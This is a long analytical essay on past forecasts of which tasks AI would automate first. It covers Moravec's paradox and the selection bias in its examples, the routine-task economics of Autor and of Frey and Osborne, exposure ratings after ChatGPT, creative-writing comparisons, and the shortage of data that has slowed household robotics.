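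Suppose tasks are spread evenly over a square, with difficulty for people on one axis and difficulty for AI on the other, each running from −1 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The correlation between the two is 0. If we remove every task that is easy for both or hard for both, each remaining task has one positive difficulty and one negative. Each has an average size of 1/2, so their product averages −1/4. Each has a variance of 1/3, and dividing −1/4 by 1/3 gives a correlation of −0.75. Selecting tasks this way creates a strong negative correlation between difficulties that are unrelated across the full set.

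The table extends the calculation to cases where researchers ignore only some of those tasks. In the last column, people and machines do tend to find the same things hard, with three quarters of all tasks in the two quadrants where they agree.

| Share of "agreeing" tasks that researchers discuss | Correlation if difficulties are unrelated | Correlation if three quarters of tasks agree |
|---|---|---|
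| all | 0 | 0.38 |
| half | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| one in five | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| none | −0.75 | −0.75 |

If researchers ignore every task that is easy for both people and machines or hard for both, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is −0.75 whatever the true relationship. A list of striking examples therefore can't show that human and machine difficulty are opposed. Such a list is also of little help to forecasters, because they must already know which tasks are easy for a computer to know which belong on it. Predicting share prices and searching the web, for example, are both hard for people.

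Allen Newell, another founder of AI, made a version of this objection five years before Moravec's book. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was easy to automate and recognition was hard. In his account, the field had split in the late 1950s. One group used programs that manipulated symbols for games, theorems and puzzles, while the other used systems based on continuous quantities to recognise letters, speech and images. Each group chose tasks that suited its methods, so which tasks looked easy for computers depended partly on which group was programming them.

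The argument is less damaging to Erdil than to the popular version of the paradox, because he does not claim that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are opposed across all tasks. He thinks they would naturally go together, since brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, but that the relationship is hidden because natural selection optimized people more for some tasks than for others. Selected examples neither support nor refute that claim.

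### What the available studies show

A fair test would draw tasks at random, including physical work, from a list compiled without AI in mind. It would measure human difficulty by how long people take or how often they fail, and measure AI difficulty separately. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) proposed an experiment to measure both consistently, because earlier research had not. Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmark makers often select tasks that are hard for current models compared with people, which is close to the selection Narayanan complains about.

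No study found so far passes this test, but several measure part of what it requires. Kwa and colleagues' own work at METR found the strongest relationship. On 170 tasks, mostly in software, models failed more often the longer a task took human experts, and the logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and such a wide range makes a strong correlation easier to get.

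Other studies that recorded how well people performed also found a positive relationship between human and model performance. *HUME* (2025) ranked 19 combinations of a text task and a language by how well people and models did, and found a correlation of 0.52 between the two rankings. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested seven kinds of confusing sentence and found a rank correlation of up to 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. But the recent model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed, so even a real relationship may not help much in predicting what a strong model can do.

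The relationship mostly disappears when researchers use labels or indirect measures of human difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question in six datasets was for AI. It compared these estimates with school grade, experts' ratings, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The correlation with the number of steps was 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another.

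*AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic, likewise found a median accuracy of 58% on questions that people had labelled easy, 50% on medium and 54% on hard. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that pupils' answers on which human markers disagreed were not reliably harder for models to mark. Perhaps these are bad measures of what people find hard. That would explain the difference between the two groups of studies without assuming any special gap between humans and machines.

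Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, come closest to testing a broad sample of tasks. They took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, gave examples of them to 41 language models, and asked people with experience of the work whether a manager would accept the results without changes. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. From a starting point of 60%, the success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long. In about half of the job families, they detected no relationship between task length and success.

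Their sample has a selection problem of its own. They used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time. They also left out purely physical work, so the study could include a plumber's paperwork but not pipe fitting. Removing these tasks, which are the hardest for AI, could weaken a positive relationship or hide a negative one.

None of these studies found the strong negative relationship that the popular version of the paradox implies. But they all compare tasks done on a computer. Moravec contrasted different kinds of work, and his contrast can hold even if difficulty for humans is an excellent guide to difficulty for machines within each kind. Rewiring a mansion is presumably harder than replacing a socket for robots as well as electricians, and proving a famous conjecture is harder than solving a homework problem for AI as well as mathematicians.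 Neither fact helps predict whether machines will replace the socket or prove the conjecture first. The forecasts that went most wrong compared different kinds of work in this way.

### Both arguments at the end of 2026

Erdil's order has done well so far. AI systems now prove research-level theorems and complete long programming tasks, while people still do most of the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Comparing mathematics and software with each of those three jobs gives six pairs, and he got the order right in all six. He deserves less credit for software, because AI could already write simple programs by early 2023. His prediction about mathematics was bolder, since the LEAP panel was still underestimating AI's progress in it almost a year after his essay.

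Six correct pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all reflect the same contrast between desk work and manual work. A forecaster could have got them right without any theory of evolution, by assuming that robots would arrive late.

Vision is a harder case for the theory. It is ancient, essential for survival and nearly uniform among healthy people, so Erdil's rule would place it after mathematics. Yet computers learned to recognise objects in the 2010s, long before they could do research mathematics. Erdil can answer that huge collections of images made up for the machines' worse learning methods, which his condition about data allows. That is plausible, but he doesn't say how much data it takes to outweigh a given amount of evolution. When the two conditions conflict, as they did for vision, the theory can explain either order afterwards but can't predict which will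 occur.

Narayanan maintains that AI "reasoning in a way that can replace human expertise" in open-ended fields such as law and science remains unsolved. He warns against generalising from closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. He suggests that in open-ended fields AI may lack immediate feedback on which arguments are good, or may reach the limits of what anyone knows. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens his comparison with chess, because a chess program chooses from a short list of legal moves, whereas nobody could have listed the ideas that the proof might need. It doesn't settle whether AI can replace experts in fields such as law, because mathematicians can check a proof in a way that lawyers can't check a legal strategy.

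Mertens and colleagues found mixed results for more open-ended work. Law had the lowest success rate of any job family, but experienced workers judged 49.8% of the models' legal work good enough to use without changes. The newest models in the study date from the third quarter of 2025, so today's systems should do better. A law firm could not replace its lawyers with a system that failed half the time, and by that standard Narayanan was right about the models in the study, but calling the work "unsolved" was already wrong if the standard is a successful demonstration.

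METR's results also give little support to the idea of a fixed barrier. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as novelty and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that nobody can learn it without the older abilities it rests on. AI systems without bodies have now learned to prove important theorems, which counts against the strong form of that idea. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have picked up some of the older knowledge indirectly.

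His warning about robotics is more useful. People often treat Moravec's paradox as a reason not to worry about robots for a long time, and he replies that a breakthrough could come tomorrow. People once said the same about vision, until performance jumped around 2012. Most of the necessary ideas had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but researchers had lacked the graphics chips to make them work. As of December 2026, robotics hasn't made a similar jump, though robots have gone from laboratory demonstrations to folding laundry in real homes. The warning gives no probability, so no outcome could prove it wrong, but it shows why a skill's evolutionary age is a poor reason to be confident that machines will acquire it late.

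Narayanan concludes that society doesn't need to predict breakthroughs, because new technology takes so long to spread that people have time to react. The slow spread of driverless taxis supports his view, since Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. A hacking tool is different, because one person can do serious harm with it the day it first works.

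## Why routine work was expected to fall before creative work

Labour economists also predicted an order, based on whether anybody could write down the rules for a task rather than on how hard people find it. Bookkeeping follows rules that fit in a manual and novel-writing doesn't, so on this view computers would take over bookkeeping and people would still write the novels.

### Work that follows rules

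Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave this argument its standard form. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. A modern computer is far faster and cheaper, but in their account it still carries out stored instructions that specify what to do in every case. They call a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so was much of the work that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do.

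Many tasks that nearly everyone can do fail the test. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had written that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that studying the theory of the motor car can't replace a driver's skill. Autor and colleagues therefore classed driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting on a cheque as non-routine, along with work that needs creativity, general problem-solving or persuasion.

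In their model of the economy, output is *Q* = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ*N*ᵝ, where *R* is routine labour, *C* is computer capital, *N* is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. The model adds *R* and *C* together because computers and routine workers can replace each other. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and the wage for routine work falls with the price of computing. Non-routine workers gain because each has more routine input to work with. For example, if β is one half, quadrupling *R* + *C* doubles the value of an extra hour of non-routine work.

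The model fitted the past well. In American data from 1960 to 1998, workers began to move out of routine tasks in the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Autor and colleagues estimated that the model could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

The model was weaker as a forecast, and they hedged it. They wrote that creative and problem-solving tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and noted in a footnote that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part. "Non-routine" was a label for everything that nobody knew how to program in 2003. Some of those tasks might stay out of reach for a century and others for five years, and the model provided no way to tell which.

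### Three bottlenecks and 702 occupations

Driving soon showed the problem. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, recall that Levy and Murnane wrote in 2004 that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" for a left turn against oncoming traffic, six years before Google announced its first driverless cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that the line between routine and non-routine work no longer marked the limit of automation. Given enough data, they argued, machines could already do almost any task, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks:

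- perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home
- creative intelligence, meaning the ability to produce ideas or objects that are both new and valuable
- social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others.

To turn this into a ranking, Frey and Osborne met with machine learning researchers and picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. From O\*NET, they took nine measures of what each job demands, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then trained a *Gaussian process classifier*, a statistical method that can fit curved relationships, to predict the 70 labels from the nine measures, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. These estimates could differ from the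 original labels. For example, they had labelled waiters 0, but the classifier put waiters' probability of automation at 0.94.

| Occupation | Probability of automation | Place among the 702 (1 is safest) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 123 |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 | 130 |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | 135 |
| Electricians | 0.15 | 192 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 265 |
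| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 | 531 |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | 641 |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 702 |

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is best known for its estimate that 47% of American employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. Frey and Osborne also said that the probabilities could serve as a rough timeline, so they were also forecasting the order in which occupations would be automated. They expected a first wave to take most transport, office and factory jobs over perhaps a decade or two. Progress would then slow down, and creative and social work would come last.

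Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of their labels and checking it against the other half. Given one job they had labelled automatable and one they had labelled safe, it rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This showed that their judgements were consistent, but it couldn't show that they were correct.

Frey and Osborne named manipulation as a bottleneck to automation, yet in their figures the jobs most at risk needed more manual dexterity on average (36) than the safest jobs did (22). Originality showed the opposite pattern, averaging 32 for the jobs most at risk and 51 for the safest. The training labels probably explain the dexterity result. Frey and Osborne had marked dishwashers, fast-food cooks and sewing machine operators as automatable, so the classifier had little basis for linking dexterity to low risk, and it gave restaurant cooks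 a 0.96 probability of automation.

The forecast concerns the full automation of an occupation, and people still work in all eight of these, so strictly no pair in the table can be compared yet. Comparing progress on each job's central task is more useful. AI now proves important theorems and completes long programming tasks, while no robot is known to have wired a house, though Frey and Osborne thought electricians were about three times as likely to be automated as mathematicians. Taxi driving supports their forecast, since driverless taxis were carrying passengers before AI proved a publishable theorem.

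### The step that failed

In 2003 Autor and colleagues called the need for explicit instructions "a binding constraint". This was true of programs at the time, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to supply the rules.

Frey and Osborne described how Google Translate could improve by comparing its output with United Nations documents that experts had translated into six languages. They also thought that large databases of code might let algorithms learn to write programs, and that these algorithms would eventually do it better than people. Yet their table gave software developers a 0.042 probability of being automated. Their classifier used nine measures of each occupation, none of which recorded how much code was available to learn from.

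They still assumed that someone had to write rules for judging creative work, even though programmers no longer had to write rules for doing it. They argued that producing something new was easy, and that programs had been drawing pictures and composing music for years. The main obstacle was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly" to put them into a program, and they saw no engineering solution because tastes differ and change.

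Language models needed neither kind of rule. In pretraining, every page is an example of what people thought worth writing, and developers can then train the model further on people's choices between two answers. Someone who can't explain why one joke is funnier than another can still pick the funnier one, and with enough of these choices, developers don't need a definition of what's funny. Polanyi was right that people can't state the rules of many things they do well, but machines can still learn to do some of those things from examples and people's choices.

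Much of the theory still holds. Frey and Osborne wrote that computers do relatively well when "the criteria for success are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated", and this remains true, though for a different reason. A clear criterion used to help programmers write the instructions, but now it provides the score for reinforcement learning, so a system can make many attempts without a person marking each one.

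Frey and Osborne's forecast about manipulation has also held up. They thought this bottleneck was unlikely to be fully resolved within a decade or two, and 13 years later the best household robots still fold laundry several times more slowly than a shop worker. They were also right that engineers can remove much of the need for dexterity by making the surroundings predictable, for example by prefabricating parts of a building in a factory. Robots in industrial laundries benefit from similar predictability when they fold identical white towels.

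### Exposure ratings after ChatGPT

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) drew up a new ranking in *GPTs are GPTs*, soon after language models became popular. They called a task *exposed* if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 separately applied this test to the tasks in the O\*NET catalogue. The main measure counted a task fully if ChatGPT alone would be enough to save that much time, and half if someone would first have to build extra software around the model.

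Frey and Osborne had found that better-paid and better-educated workers were safer, but Eloundou and colleagues found them more exposed. In the human ratings, average exposure was 6% for jobs that need almost no preparation, 4% for jobs that people enter through an apprenticeship, and 47% for jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. Writers, who were near the safe end of Frey and Osborne's 2013 table, had an exposure of 82.5%, and translators had 82.4%. The human raters judged all of a mathematician's tasks to be exposed if tasks that needed extra software counted in full.

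Routine office work stayed near the front of the expected order. Frey and Osborne gave tax preparers a 0.99 probability of automation in 2013, and on the same generous 2023 measure they were fully exposed. GPT-4 also rated proofreaders and correspondence clerks among the most exposed workers. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their ratings with several older ones at once, exposure rose with the amount of routine mental work in a job and fell with the amount of routine manual work. Other things being equal, moving from 0 to 1 on Frey and Osborne's probability lowered human-rated exposure by only about four percentage points. The economists of 2003 were still right about clerks, but writers and mathematicians had joined the clerks at the front, and manual workers had moved to the back.

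Events since 2023 mostly support the new order. Programming was the skill most strongly associated with exposure in the comparison, and AI systems now complete programming tasks that take experts many hours. Developments in mathematics have also matched the raters' expectations, and skilled trades have changed little.

Some of this success was built into the method. The raters considered only language models and software built on them, so manual work was bound to come last, whatever happened in robotics. Exposure is also about saving time, and a famous proof doesn't show how much time a system saves. A system might solve a great problem and still save the average mathematician little time, or it might save thousands of people half their working week without producing anything newsworthy.

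The ratings did worst on reasoning. Jobs that depend heavily on science or critical thinking were rated as less exposed, other skills being equal. Eloundou and colleagues presented this as a finding about the models of the time, and it was reasonable for those models. It looks poor as a forecast, because proving a new theorem requires critical thinking. GPT-4's ratings were less cautious than the human ones. It rated ChatGPT alone as able to halve the time for all of a mathematician's tasks, which was plainly false in 2023. GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed widely about which tasks ChatGPT alone could speed up this much, with a correlation of only 0.22 between their ratings of individual tasks.

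### Forecasting from the systems of the day

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the economists made the same kind of mistake. Each generation of forecasters looks at what AI can do at the time and assumes that future AI will do the same things better, plus some related tasks. Erdil gives four examples.

His first example is Frey and Osborne, whom he quotes as saying that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer who can write rules for every contingency. They did write that, but they added that data was removing this limit, so his criticism applies better to the 2003 model. It also applies to Frey and Osborne's treatment of creativity.

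The second is the idea of AI systems as "prediction machines", which became popular among economists in the 2010s. At the time, the leading systems learned from labelled examples to predict things such as what a photograph showed, and economists reasoned that AI would make prediction cheap. Erdil thinks generative AI overturned this idea, but the phrase still fits better than he allows, because pretraining consists entirely of prediction. Its users failed to guess that a system which predicts the next word well enough can write an essay or a program.

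In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which was fair at the time. But anyone who used the table to predict AI's abilities in 2025 would have missed nearly all the important ones.

The last example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, Acemoglu used Eloundou and colleagues' estimate that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. He assumed that automating 23% of those tasks would be profitable, a figure he took from a study of computer vision. Labour costs on the automated tasks would fall by 30%, and since labour is about half the total cost, total costs on those tasks would fall by 15%. Multiplying 20% by 23% by 15% gives about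 0.7%.

The arithmetic is correct, and Erdil calls the result a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better". He objects to the 20% figure for exposed tasks because it includes only tasks that models could help with in 2023. If half of all tasks became exposed and the other numbers stayed the same, the estimate would be 1.7%, though the other numbers would presumably change too.

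Erdil accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For other tasks, he prefers to reason from how the brain does them and what data is available, as he did in his essay on Moravec's paradox. In March 2025 he used this reasoning to argue that scientific skill doesn't protect a job, since evolution has had little time to make people good at science. He has been right in mathematics at least. But Moravec also compared computers with the brain, and he wrongly expected robots to be cooking gourmet meals by 2010. Forecasters who drop extrapolation don't necessarily get a better method, and they lose the one check that keeps them close to the evidence.

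### Has creative work arrived?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a blog post titled *DALL•E 2* on 6 April 2022, the day the company unveiled the image generator of that name. He recalled that ten years earlier, most people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then mental work, and creative work perhaps "someday". "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order," he wrote. His evidence was that DALL·E 2 could produce a complete picture, while the best programming assistant was still very far from producing a complete program.

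Altman had once held the conventional view himself. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying in 2014 that computers were "nowhere near" being any good at cases that need judgement, creativity or empathy. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew a different conclusion about jobs, and thought "strictly repetitive" ones the most likely to disappear (Fortune, 2024). The two views are compatible, because AI may learn creative tasks before routine ones and still replace more workers in routine jobs.

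Whether AI can do creative work yet depends heavily on who is judging. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) collects studies that seem to contradict one another. In one, ordinary readers preferred AI texts to work by canonical authors, including Shakespeare. In another, literary critics ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above those of GPT-4.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) ran the most informative comparison in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Each writer received 20 extracts from the imitated author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content. Three language models from 2024 got the same instructions. The writers and 131 members of the public then judged pairs of passages without knowing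 which ones humans had written. The writers never judged their own passages.

When the models were given only instructions, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while the public preferred it in 44%. The companion study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), with 516 general readers, also found that trained readers strongly preferred the human text and that general readers thought the AI text was better written.

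Chakrabarty and Dhillon then *fine-tuned* one of the models, GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs (56 out of 90), and the public preferred it in 69%. The experts also judged the AI passage closer to the original author's style in 81% of pairs.

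A written description of an author's style, with 20 samples, wasn't enough to satisfy the experts, but training on the author's books was. This reversal bears directly on the economists' mistake because nobody had to say what made the books good. The fine-tuned versions covered fewer authors and used only one of the three models, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large change.

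Frey and Osborne had also correctly predicted that people would keep disagreeing about whether a machine's work was creative. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, members of the public scored between 0.07 and 0.22. The experts agreed much more, but some were shaken to learn which passages they had preferred. One wondered whether she had been rewarding readability over originality. Despite this disagreement, the machine wrote passages that experts liked.

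These results don't show that AI can match the best writers. The passages were about a page long, and an outline supplied the content, so the models didn't have to invent or sustain a plot. They were also imitating other writers' voices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared them with talented writers early in their careers, because the judges might have recognised the original authors' work. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better from instructions alone.

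AI can now produce creative writing that general readers find passable, and it can please experts over a single page if it has an author's books to learn from. None of these comparisons shows an AI writing a whole novel that critics would rank with the best. AI has gone further in mathematics, where it has settled problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades. Altman's reversed order, with creative work ahead of mental work, fits the early and passable results, but at the highest level mathematics seems to have come first.

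## How available data put language ahead of manipulation

A machine can learn from examples only if somebody has recorded them. People had recorded language for centuries, but hardly anyone had recorded how people use their hands. OpenAI spent several years finding out how much this lack of data mattered.

### OpenAI's household robot

In June 2016, six months after OpenAI was founded, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published its technical goals (OpenAI, 2016). One was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. Techniques already existed for specific chores, and they believed that learning algorithms could eventually become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. Another goal was to build an agent that understands language. They wrote that promising algorithms existed for translation and question answering, but not for carrying on a conversation, fully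 understanding a document or following complex instructions.

The list has no dates and doesn't rank the goals, so it isn't strictly a forecast of the order in which they would be reached. Still, a reader in 2016 would have concluded that the robot needed better versions of known methods, while conversation needed methods that nobody had. ChatGPT could hold a conversation by the end of 2022, but home robots were only beginning to fold laundry in real households in 2026.

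OpenAI's robotics work did produce one famous result. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a system entirely in simulation and then used it to solve the puzzle with a real five-fingered hand. They varied the simulated world more and more as training went on, so that the system could work in the real world as if it were one more variation.

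OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, explained why in *What could make AI conscious?*, an interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent. His team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data from the robots' own practice. He had since come to think that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", but that robots had nothing comparable to pretrain on. He said a lack of data was holding robotics back, while other fields had plenty.

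### Why text is a better record than video

A page of text is a complete record of what the writer did, word by word, so a model that learns to predict the next word is practising the action it will later perform. A video of someone folding a towel, by contrast, shows the towel and the hands, but not how hard the fingers press or what commands a robot's motors would need to produce the same movement.

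Learning from video also takes a lot of compute. Zaremba pointed out that a word carries a lot of information in a few bits, whereas even a few frames of video take orders of magnitude more compute to process. He expected a model good enough to control a robot from video to be huge, and so hard to run in real time.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. At 250 words a minute, day and night, a person reads about 131 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years. The training text alone comes to less than that, because his figure includes images.

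The largest dataset Goldberg knew of from remotely controlled robots held about one year of data and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the text used to train language models would take 100,000 years.

The arithmetic assumes that robot data is collected at a constant rate. Nobody expects that, including Goldberg, who uses the figure to argue for faster collection. If the stock of robot data doubled every year, it would grow 100,000-fold in about 17 years. The arithmetic also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot data. Nobody knows how the two actually compare, though a thousand recordings of the same towel surely teach less than a thousand different books.

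Goldberg also assumes that a general-purpose robot needs as much robot data as a chatbot needs text. That is probably too pessimistic, because a robot can get much of its knowledge from other sources. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google researchers started with a model trained on text and images, which could already identify objects such as bananas, and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first *vision-language-action model*, which takes in a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements.

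Datasets have grown since Goldberg wrote. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) released more than 3,500 hours of recordings from two-armed robots and lists AgiBot-World, with about 3,000 hours, as the closest in size. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, used over 7,200 hours from the company's own robots and more than 100,000 hours that people recorded with handheld grippers. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore as they worked. The table compares these with 100,000 years, or 876 million hours (100,000 × 8,760).

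| Data | How people or robots produced it | Hours | Times smaller than 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot-World | robots, mostly one expensive model | about 3,000 | 290,000 |
| *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* | robots, one cheap model | 3,500 | 250,000 |
| Xiaomi's own robots | robots in many homes | 7,200 | 120,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues | people wearing cameras | 20,854 | 42,000 |
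| Xiaomi's handheld grippers | people holding a robot's gripper | 100,000 | 8,800 |
| Ambi Robotics | robots sorting packages | 193,000 | 4,500 |

These counts are rough. *Scalable Behavior Cloning* puts an older dataset, DROID, at 350 hours, while the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) puts it at 500. Even so, recordings from general-purpose robots are more than 100,000 times smaller than Goldberg's measure of text and images. The gap shrinks to less than a tenth of that only when the count includes recordings from people holding grippers or from single-purpose machines.

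### Four ways to get more data

The most direct way to collect robot data is *teleoperation*, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task by remote control. This yields video together with the exact position of every joint, which is what a model needs. But each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time and the use of a robot. Xiaomi's researchers add that the recordings tend to be repetitive and to cover few tasks and places.

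Cheaper equipment makes manipulation data easier to collect. The *Scalable Behavior Cloning* robots cost $8,000 per station, compared with $30,000 for the robot used for AgiBot-World. A person can also collect data without a robot, by using a handheld gripper that records its own movements in a kitchen or a shop. A model trained on this data learns how to move a gripper but not how to move a particular robot's arm, so Xiaomi needed a second stage of training on about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots. Adapting a model to a new robot body may be getting easier, since Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its models can do so with a few hours of data.

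With a model of the physics, a developer can simulate as much robot practice as it can pay for in compute. Goldberg says this works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes from one spot to the next, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. OpenAI's robot hand shows that simulation can work for manipulation, but that was one hand with one rigid plastic cube, and varying the friction of a cube is much easier than simulating a pile of wet laundry.

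Videos of people are far more plentiful. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, but extracting precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture is very hard, and he didn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Six months later, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on imprecise movements instead. They used existing software to estimate hand positions from head-mounted camera video and relied on the amount of data to make up for the noise in the estimates. The model then needed only about 50 hours of carefully matched human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings to connect human hands to robot ones, though most of the test tasks also took 100 robot demonstrations each. So Goldberg may have been right that precise movements are hard to extract, but overestimated how much precision robots need. However, the head-mounted cameras pointed straight at the wearer's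 hands, which isn't true of most YouTube videos.

The remaining source of data is robots already in commercial use. Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Customers pay for the sorting, and the company gets the data at no extra cost. But a robot has to be good enough to sell before it can collect any data this way, and the data it then collects is mainly about the job it can already do. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, then expanding to similar ones. He co-founded Ambi, so he is recommending his own company's strategy, though it has produced more hours of data than any other source in the table.

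### How much robots improve with more data

Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. Its error in predicting hand movements fit *a* − *b* log(*hours*) almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.998), so each doubling of the data reduced the error by the same amount. On real robots, average task completion was 0.30 with 1,000 hours and rose with each increase in data. With the full amount of video and the matched recordings, the average success rate was 54% better than without either.

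Xiaomi's researchers did a similar experiment with an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of about 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. The model began to memorise its training data and got worse on new recordings when trained on the two smaller amounts, but it kept improving with the two larger ones. Making the model bigger helped less than adding data, so they concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

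Smaller studies have also found that robots improve with more data. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) found steady gains from more demonstrations and from corrections, in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. *AXIS* (2026), which let volunteers steer simulated robots through a web browser, found that its gains grew with the amount of data.

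These results support the idea that robots were short of data, but they don't show how much data would be enough. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours takes a little over four doublings, and reaching 876 million hours would take another 15. The straight line also has to bend eventually, because an error can't fall below zero.

### What robots could do in late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November. Its best-known result comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers, with 96% success. A second model kept track of the overall job. The company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made,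 how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line.

Although a 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid, it is poor for a car factory. If the figure applies to each bracket separately, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two thirds of the time. It did worse at less repetitive chores. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the robot closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, up from 0% with the earlier model, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time.

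The bigger surprise of the autumn was that general-purpose language models could control robots directly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The model practiced each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

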